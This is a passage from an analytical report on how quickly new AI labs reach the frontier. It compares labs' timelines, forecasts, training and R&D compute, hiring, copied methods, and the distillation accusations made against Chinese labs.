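In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever explained why he isn't following the usual route. He said that making models bigger had driven progress since 2020, but that the field now needed new ideas, above all because models generalise much less well than people do. If he is right, SSI may be working on something that the ECI would measure poorly until it was finished. SSI shows that a well-funded lab can go two and a half years without releasing anything, but this is weak evidence of how hard the frontier is to reach.

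Several newer labs have also chosen other approaches. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025 and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. AMI Labs raised about as much for models that don't work mainly by predicting text. Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years for Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning experiments and has no plans for a general chatbot. By October, neither Ineffable nor AMI Labs had released a model.

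### Meta: a new team with old resources

Meta began its restart with far more resources than any start-up has. It had been releasing its Llama models since February 2023, and it had large clusters of chips and could pay for more with income from Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024 it was about five months behind the frontier.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, went badly. Critics accused Meta of training it on benchmark questions, which a former Meta AI executive denied.

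That June, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and told it to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web (2026). He hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Fortune (2026) reported, and Wang and Zuckerberg then rebuilt the AI team from scratch, which dismayed some staff.

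Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026. Wang said his team had spent nine months replacing Meta's training infrastructure, model architecture and data pipelines. The period is ten months if counted from the announcement of the new unit. By Epoch AI's June scores, Muse Spark was about four months behind the frontier, whereas Meta's best earlier model had been more than 19 months behind in February.

According to Fortune (2026), Meta says its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the computing. Since Llama 4 had disappointed, this shows how much room Meta had to improve, but not that it had become more efficient than its rivals.

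The nine months also exclude much of Meta's earlier work. Wang's team replaced the software and the model design, but it didn't have to raise money or wait for a first cluster, and Meta already had people who had run large training jobs. Muse Spark therefore shows how quickly a rich company can recover from a failed model. A start-up would need longer, even with an equally good team.

Meta then released Muse Spark 1.1 in July and Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the day before Reflection released Beam's weights. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model. But Thinking Machines has since published results in which its Inkling 2 Small, with fewer than half as many active parameters, outscored Muse Spark Open on all five coding and research tests with scores for both models.

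### Xiaomi: level with Moonshot in a year

Xiaomi could pay for AI research out of its income from phones, household electronics and cars. Its first MiMo model dates from about April 2025 and had only 7 billion parameters.

A year later, MiMo V2.5 Pro had 1 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion were active. At the end of April 2026, it tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 54 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 52. GPT-5.5 led all models with 60, six points ahead of the best open-weight models. A year earlier, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had been 13 points.

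The gap was wider on harder tests. On research-level physics problems, the models from Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored between 4% and 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On difficult command-line tasks, the three scored between 43% and 46%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

MiMo V2.5 Pro has no ECI score, but it would have narrowly qualified as near-frontier if it was as good as Kimi K2.6 across all subjects. It is also unclear when Xiaomi began serious work on large models, so its interval is less certain than Meta's. Xiaomi went from a small first model to a tie for the open-weight lead in 12 months, but it must have started work before that first model.

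In October, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro led the open-weight models with 46 points on a revised version of the index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took the lead in November.

### Has entry become harder?

The labs that started in 2023 weren't much closer to the frontier at the same age. Mistral Large was 11.5 months behind the frontier when Mistral was ten months old, and DeepSeek-V2 was almost 14 months behind when DeepSeek was 13 months old. Both labs released a near-frontier model within the next eight months. Reflection's Beam had a similar lag of ten to twelve months, about 12 months in.

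But a lag of a given length is harder to make up now. DeepSeek-V2 was only three points below the best model of its time, so a small improvement could erase most of its lag. Thinking Machines' Inkling had a shorter lag but was at least 12 points below the best model, so the company needs a larger improvement to do the same.

Thinking Machines is also the clearest case of a slower start. It released Inkling at 17 months. At the same age, xAI was probably already near the frontier, and Mistral had been there for two months. Lack of money is unlikely to explain slower starts among start-ups in general, since Reflection had raised more before Beam than Mistral had before Mistral Large 2.

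The evidence is still thin because it comes from only three start-ups, one of which has released nothing and another of which says it isn't trying to build the strongest model. Moonshot needed almost three years, and neither Thinking Machines nor Reflection has had that long. So far, the late starters with established businesses behind them have done better than the new companies.

### Forecasts for the new labs

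FutureSearch has published forecasts of when each new lab will have a frontier model. It gives Reflection a 10% chance of having one by June 2028, 25% by September 2029 and 50% by October 2031. Its median date for Ineffable Intelligence is in 2036. It expects Discovery Loop to need many years and thinks the lab may never have one.

By this forecast, Reflection would take six years from its change of direction, more than twice as long as Moonshot took to come within six months of the frontier. Part of the difference is that FutureSearch seems to require a model that matches the best from the leading companies, a standard that Mistral, for example, has never met. Still, DeepSeek and xAI both came within three months of the frontier in less than two years, so FutureSearch must be assuming that conditions have become far worse since then.

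That assumption affects nearly all the forecasts. FutureSearch moved its estimate to a later date for one lab after another after considering the obstacles that new labs face. The forecasts therefore aren't independent, and if the assumption is too pessimistic, most of the estimated dates will be too late.

They also reflect both a lab's ability and what happens to it as a business. FutureSearch allows for a buyer ending Reflection's independent work, which is reasonable given Nvidia's interest. It expects Reflection to have annual revenue of about $60 million at the end of 2027, while the SpaceX lease costs $1.8 billion a year. But a lab can change owners and still build a frontier model, as xAI did after SpaceX bought it.

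In August, FutureSearch gave a median release date of 25 January 2027 for Reflection's main model, with a 10% chance of a release by 15 October 2026. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October, more than three months before the median.

A good forecaster should be surprised like this about one time in ten, so a single early release proves little. The forecaster's reasoning is more revealing than the missed date. The SpaceX chips had become available only in June, and the forecaster had thought that nobody could fit pretraining and post-training into three months. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that training Beam took two months.

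FutureSearch also gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index at some point before 2028. That seems fair. Beam was 16 points behind Xiaomi's model in October, but first place has changed hands every month or two, and leading for a single day would count.

The forecast for SSI has much less evidence behind it than the one for Reflection, because anyone can download and test Reflection's model, Beam, while SSI has published nothing. FutureSearch still puts SSI's median not far from Reflection's. The Reflection forecast will also be easier to check, since the company reportedly plans to release a larger version of Beam in early 2027.

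## How much compute each entrant used

Reflection's Beam and DeepSeek-V3 each took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while Reflection used 10,500 much faster ones for reinforcement learning alone. On top of its lease from SpaceX, Reflection has agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius more than $1 billion for computing, according to Turing Post.

Training compute is the arithmetic used to train one released model. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models over a period, usually a year, and companies report it as a sum of money. The chips a lab owns or rents limit both, but the lab also needs chips to serve customers.

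xAI shows how far apart these can be. At the end of 2025 it had chips equal to about 650,000 H100s, each capable of just under 10^15 operations a second. Running at 35% of full speed, they could have repeated Grok 3's training in about 18 days and DeepSeek-V3's in about four hours. The number of chips a lab has therefore tells us little about the size of any one training run.

The next table gives the available figures for six labs. A dash marks a missing figure.

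| Lab | One training run, in FLOP | R&D compute in a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 (GPT-4.5) | $5 billion (2024) | equal to about 400,000 H100s (end of 2024) |
| xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 (Grok 3) | – | equal to 600,000 to 700,000 H100s (end of 2025) |
| Zhipu | 4.4 × 10^24 (GLM-4.5) | $216 million (to June 2025) | mostly rented, number unknown |
| MiniMax | – | $141 million (to September 2025) | rented, number unknown |
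| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | – | 10,000 A100s and an unknown number of newer chips |
| Reflection | 3.3 × 10^24 (Beam) | – | at least 10,500 GB300s, rented |

Epoch AI worked out how many chips OpenAI had from the disclosed electrical capacity of the company's data centres, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. This method doesn't work for Meta because it also uses its chips to run Facebook and Instagram. At the end of 2025, while its new lab was building Muse Spark, Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its computing power to choose which posts and adverts to show.

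### Training compute of the near-frontier models

The table below gives the training compute of labs' first near-frontier models. It also includes GPT-4 for comparison, Grok 3 because xAI's finishing date is uncertain, and two recent start-up models that were not near the frontier. The figures for the two start-ups come from the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. The others come from Epoch AI, which grades its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", from most to least certain.

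| Model | Release | Training compute, in FLOP | Confidence | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 1 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Confident | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 0.16 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 0.28 |
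| Inkling | July 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | by formula | 0.53 |
| Beam | October 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 | by formula | 0.16 |

The calculations for the last two are

Inkling: 6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Beam: 6 × (23 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark are missing because Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for either. The closest Zhipu model with an estimate is GLM-4.7, from December 2025, at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5's figure is almost twice the original Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP because Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further.

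The estimates vary in quality because labs disclose different things. DeepSeek published its parameter and token counts, so anyone can apply the formula. For Grok-2, Epoch AI used the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. It estimated the compute of the first Mistral Large from the known cost of training and the hourly price charged by Scaleway, a French cloud provider. For Mistral Large 2, it combined those details with information about the cluster and benchmark scores.

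Estimating compute from benchmark scores means fitting a curve to models whose compute is known, then reading off the compute a given score normally requires. When Epoch AI tested this by leaving out known models one at a time, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. It will overestimate the compute of any unusually efficient lab, so Mistral Large 2's figure is poor evidence of how efficient Mistral was.

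Epoch AI has also revised its estimates. Its mid-2025 list put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. By June 2026, it had cut the Grok 3 estimate by a quarter and raised the GPT-4.5 estimate sixfold. It had also changed some of its grades, lowering Grok 3's from the best to the second-best. The difference between Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2 is therefore too small to be meaningful. The ninefold difference between Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 is much more likely to be real, since both estimates have the best grade.

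The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Inkling is just over this threshold, even though it was about 11 months behind the frontier at release. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 were nearer the frontier but are under the threshold.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The formula covers pretraining and leaves out most of what Reflection and Thinking Machines did afterwards. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating practice answers. In the early days of reasoning models, SemiAnalysis described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. That was true of DeepSeek-V3, whose entire post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the total, but Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7 million GPU-hours.

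Beam's Nvidia GB300 chips can each do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, they would have done about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in those four weeks, nearly 20 times as many as Beam's pretraining took. But chips run far below full speed when a model generates text, because it writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. In the appendix to their study of R&D spending, Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 1 to 10% of full speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% during pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning would then have used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining at 1%, and almost twice as much at 10%.

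The lower figure is probably closer, judging by the number of practice attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If Beam's 100 million attempts averaged 35,000 tokens each, they needed about 6.4 × 10^23 operations, which matches the 1% case. Reaching 10% would have required about 350,000 tokens per attempt on average, which seems implausible because Reflection was training the model to be brief.

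Beam's reinforcement learning probably took less arithmetic than its pretraining but much more chip time. Running at 35% of full speed, the same kind of chip could have done the pretraining in about 1 million GPU-hours, a seventh of what the reinforcement learning took. Training compute in FLOP therefore understates what a lab like Reflection spends, and the error will grow as labs do more reinforcement learning.

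FLOP counts also leave out the ordinary processors that run the practice tasks. According to Marshall, Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model can try out code. That figure includes tests and experiments. The company used as many as 883,006 virtual processors at once, rented from Google and Amazon.

Thinking Machines also put most of Inkling's post-training compute into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts in two long runs. Inkling has nearly twice as many active parameters as Beam, but made less than a third as many attempts. If the attempts were of similar length, reinforcement learning added only a few per cent to Inkling's total compute. Inkling's combined score on a set of reasoning tests was still improving steadily as the reinforcement learning compute multiplied, so the company had reason to use more reinforcement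 learning in later models.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's much-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3. Its technical report adds up the GPU-hours:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
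| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The total would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu consider plausible. DeepSeek didn't rent the chips, and buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out salaries, earlier research and experiments, earlier models such as V2, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. It therefore doesn't show what a new lab would need to spend to repeat DeepSeek's work. If DeepSeek's final runs took between 10 and 23% of its research computing, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of research computing in total. That would still exclude staff, and High-Flyer had already spent about $155 million on its second cluster.

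DeepSeek's $5.6 million is still a fair price for V3's training run itself, as long as it is compared with other runs on the same terms. If its chips ran at 35% of full speed, Grok 3's training would have taken about 280 million H100-hours, or roughly 117 days on 100,000 chips, which fits the four months or so that xAI had. At $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $560 million, a hundred times as much as V3's. DeepSeek's figure is not comparable to the billions that American companies spend on data centres, which pay for many training runs and for serving customers.

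### What MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed

The best evidence on R&D compute comes from MiniMax and Zhipu, which had to disclose it when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of its released models:

1. They took a year's R&D compute from each prospectus, converting Zhipu's figure from yuan.
2. They matched it with the models released in the year that started one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model's development some months before release.
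3. They converted each model's training compute into dollars. Dividing the FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually does in an hour gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rent gives the cost.
4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the rent, the chips' efficiency and any unpublished training compute, to see how much the result could vary.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
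|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because it depends on the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Zhipu's. Denain and Wu call this figure a lower bound because they could not also remove the experiments for Hailuo from the total.

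Zhipu's total is probably too low because it counts fees paid to outside computing providers but not the cost of the machines Zhipu owns. The shares are also shares of spending. Final runs took a larger share of the computing operations, because chips sit idle more during experiments, between jobs and after crashes.

At $2 per GPU-hour, MiniMax's R&D compute budget would have rented about 8,000 GPUs for the whole year and Zhipu's about 12,000. Zhipu spent about twice its entire 2025 revenue on R&D compute. Both GPU counts are similar to High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, and the rented chips were probably faster, yet neither company came near the frontier in that period. This suggests that by 2025 a lack of chips for experiments was not the only thing holding Zhipu and MiniMax back. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek got more out of the same computing, because DeepSeek also had chips newer than the A100s.

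SpaceX's share prospectus gives a capital investment figure for xAI. SpaceX's AI unit spent $12.7 billion in 2025 on equipment and buildings that will last for years. Spread over five years, that is about $2.5 billion a year, more than ten times Zhipu's spending on R&D compute. But some of the equipment serves Grok's users, the social network X and Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing xAI's researchers used.

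Spending by newer start-ups has risen sharply since those filings. According to FutureSearch, Reflection pays roughly $150 million a month for its SpaceX chips. That is more than MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

### The hundredfold difference

Grok 3 took a hundred times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, came out four weeks later and scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both were near the frontier, so a lab in early 2025 did not need a training run of Grok 3's size to reach it.

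The difference between xAI and DeepSeek is much smaller for their first near-frontier models. Grok-2 used nine times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had four more months to learn from other labs. OpenAI also used a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek. Its GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 137.6 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 operations, while DeepSeek's March update of V3 scored 137.1 with less than a hundredth of that.

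xAI's extra compute had some benefit, as Grok 3 beat DeepSeek-V3 by six points. V3 is a fairer comparison than R1 because R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3 and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI scored do not. V3's March update cut the gap to two points with almost no additional training compute, so better post-training could have provided much of what xAI gained from its very large pretraining run, using less compute.

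A large training run was not enough to bring Zhipu to the frontier either. Epoch AI puts GLM-4, from January 2024, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, almost four times as much as DeepSeek-V3, yet even the improved version of May 2024 scored slightly below GPT-4 on MMLU. GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 later brought Zhipu closer to the frontier but seem to have used less compute, at 4.4 × 10^24 operations each, so the progress came from getting more out of each operation.

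A lab with only DeepSeek's 2,048 chips might not have been able to copy its results. The methods that reduced V3's training compute came from experiments, which count as R&D compute, and DeepSeek has not published its R&D total. If that total was large, including it would bring the ratio of xAI's compute to DeepSeek's well below a hundred. But xAI must also have used far more compute over the same period than Grok 3's training took, so the true ratio could be smaller or larger than a hundred.

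A lab can also benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Microsoft released Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, on the same day as the December version of Grok-2. Both score 131, but Phi-4 took about a thirtieth as much training compute. Microsoft trained it largely on text written by other models, and Phi-4's figure doesn't include the compute used for those models. Small models trained on such text may also do better on benchmarks than in general use.

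Differences in what companies publish also bias the comparison. Chinese labs that release their weights usually publish the numbers needed for a good estimate, while most closed labs have stopped doing so. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the hundredfold difference has lasted. The available estimates are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, and 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, about 86 times as much, but both have the lowest confidence grade.

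The models that a given amount of compute can produce have also improved quickly. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored seven points higher with a sixth of the training compute. Beam used the same amount of compute as V3 and is a far better model, but it is further behind the frontier of its time than V3 was.

Even larger reductions in compute may be possible. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, which outperformed every publicly available open base model. Magic compared the models by how well they predict text, and hasn't shown that its model would be equally good at reasoning or agent tasks after post-training.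 The $0.5 million covers only one training run, not the research that made it so cheap.

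## What new labs took from the leaders: people, methods and model outputs

A new lab doesn't have to rediscover everything the leaders know. It can hire people who have trained large models. It can copy the leaders' methods, either from papers and open-weight models or by working out how a rival must have done something. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

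### People who have done it before

Training a large model involves dozens of choices that affect one another, such as the mix of data and the shape of the network. An experienced team saves time because it can guess many of them. Yi Tay co-led work on Google's PaLM 2 before he co-founded the start-up Reka, according to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. Tay wrote in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024) that a careful lab tests its ideas in stages, for example at 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters, and carries the winners forward.

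Reka couldn't afford that. It changed many things at once and trusted its instincts, in what Tay calls "Yolo" ("you only live once") runs. It needed very few short tests before training models of 7 and 21 billion parameters. In less than a year, it matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Tay credits the team's experience for much of this. But GPT-3.5 was over a year old by then and far weaker than GPT-4, so Reka's first year is weaker evidence that experience gets a lab to the frontier quickly than that it can replace small experiments.

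Experience helped much less with the chips. Reka rented several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips, and their quality varied so much that Tay compared renting one to a lottery. Some failed every few hours because of bad cables or faulty GPUs. Others kept running but had such slow storage that saving a copy of the model could time out. Some providers accidentally deleted Reka's saved copies. Deliveries could slip by a couple of months, and Reka could rarely tell in advance what it would get. At Google, by contrast, the job that trained one 20-billion-parameter model was accidentally left running for a month and never failed.

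Reka had to write its own monitoring tools and install its own file system. Tay also had to learn software that most people outside Google already used, because Google's internal programs weren't practical for a start-up. Much of his practical knowledge was no longer useful after he left Google, though his judgement about models still was.

A lab can also manage without veterans, as DeepSeek did with its recent graduates. But DeepSeek had thousands of chips for experiments, whereas Reka had to succeed within a few attempts. Experience is probably most useful to a lab that can't run many experiments.

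People also move back to the leaders. Tay returned to Google after a year and a half, as he announced in *Returning to Google DeepMind*, and one of xAI's founders returned to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

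### Published and inferred methods

When a leader releases a new kind of model, its rivals learn that it can be done, even if the leader doesn't explain how. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first man did.

Reasoning models are the best example. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot both released full versions. Mistral released its first reasoning model nine months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

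These intervals slightly understate how far the followers were behind OpenAI, which had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The followers may also have been working on similar ideas already, in which case they only learned from o1 which one to pursue.

In an earlier example from biology, a small academic team copied most of the advance made by DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its appearance. The team knew only the broad outline of the design. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used about half as much computing by Epoch AI's estimate.

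A published design saves a new lab most of the guesswork in building a model. Chinese developers at first relied on American open models such as Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and DeepSeek's first large general-purpose model had a design close to Llama's. Moonshot then based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3 and released it between six and seven months after DeepSeek published V3's design. That interval is a reasonable guide to how long an established team with chips takes to copy a design.

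American companies now borrow from Chinese labs as well. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Relying on other labs' models can also delay a lab, as it did Reflection, which waited for a good enough Western model.

Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If that took three months, the frontier, at its recent pace, would have risen by about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by then. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since Zhipu and MiniMax still spent most of their research computing on something other than final training runs.

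### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 20%, the student is trained to match both numbers. A rival lab using a model through its public service usually sees only the finished text, but it can ask a great many questions, keep the good answers, and train its own model on them. Most people now call this distillation too. The stronger model can also be used to write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning.

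DeepSeek tried this with its own model. It took several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which were already pretrained, and trained them further on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Epoch AI gives the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
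| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is harder. GPQA Diamond has difficult four-choice science questions, so guessing gets 25%. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and on GPQA it scored less than nine points above guessing. The largest student lost the most on GPQA, which depends heavily on knowledge. This student has about as many active parameters as R1, but R1 has 671 billion in total and so can store far more facts.

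The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, or one 3,700th of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. This doesn't mean that a newcomer could match R1 for that price, because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the Qwen models.

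To measure the real saving, Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores. It would need several times as much for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the MATH figure because a lab can distil one narrow skill with very little training without improving the model much elsewhere.

Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence of how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements could explain part of that. In direct comparisons, voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, and Epoch AI thinks the mini models could have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. It concludes that distillation can plausibly reduce the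 compute needed several-fold, but calls the evidence weak.

### The accusations and the replies

The first prominent accusation came soon after DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

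| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the company allegedly wanted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
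| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools | account data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs got around this by using resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would make good training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

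Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but its post doesn't include the records an outsider would need to check this. The company also has an interest in the matter, because it supports restrictions on chip exports and argued in the same post that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Fortune (2026) described the line between improper distillation and standard industry practice as blurred. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely apply to their own models.

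None of the three companies seems to have answered Anthropic in public. Later, on 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo on Chinese distillation, according to Fudan University. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In July, Kratsios said the White House had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

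If the accusations are true, some labs may have gained much more than others. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has suggested that each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens. On that assumption, MiniMax would have collected roughly 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than half the number of tokens it used to train the Qwen students.

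The alleged numbers of exchanges don't match how close the labs came to the frontier. MiniMax allegedly had by far the most and has stayed the furthest behind of the three. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

Fudan University reported that American companies have started to cooperate against unauthorised distillation and that both houses of Congress are considering bills on it. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert urged lawmakers not to act hastily. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration seems to want to punish Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

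### Can a lab make up for ten times less compute?

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete at the frontier. The question was realistic, since Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax together. One can write a leader's effective advantage as

(leader's compute × leader's efficiency) / (follower's compute × follower's efficiency).

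Epoch AI's argument then runs as follows:

1. More compute makes better models, so a lab with a tenth of the compute needs to be ten times as efficient as the leader to keep up.
2. Only a gain that the leader doesn't share narrows the gap. If both labs learn a trick that halves the compute they need, the ratio is still ten.
3. Followers are unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders. Scarcity does encourage them to save compute, and DeepSeek produced several good ideas. But testing ideas takes chips, some methods bring larger gains at larger scale, and the leaders can pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the rules for scaling them up, and reasoning models.
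4. Copying and hiring help followers, but also leaders. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers move in both directions.
5. Distillation helps followers more, because they have stronger models to learn from. It probably reduces the compute they need several-fold, but not tenfold.

If distillation made a follower four times as efficient, for example, the leader's tenfold advantage would fall to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI therefore thinks followers probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule out that they could.

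It also gives reasons why distillation might help less than the average figures suggest. A much smaller student can't hold all of its teacher's abilities, and a distilled model may do better on familiar benchmarks than on new work. Leaders can restrict their best models to internal use or to a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. A student also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, which takes chips and practice environments.

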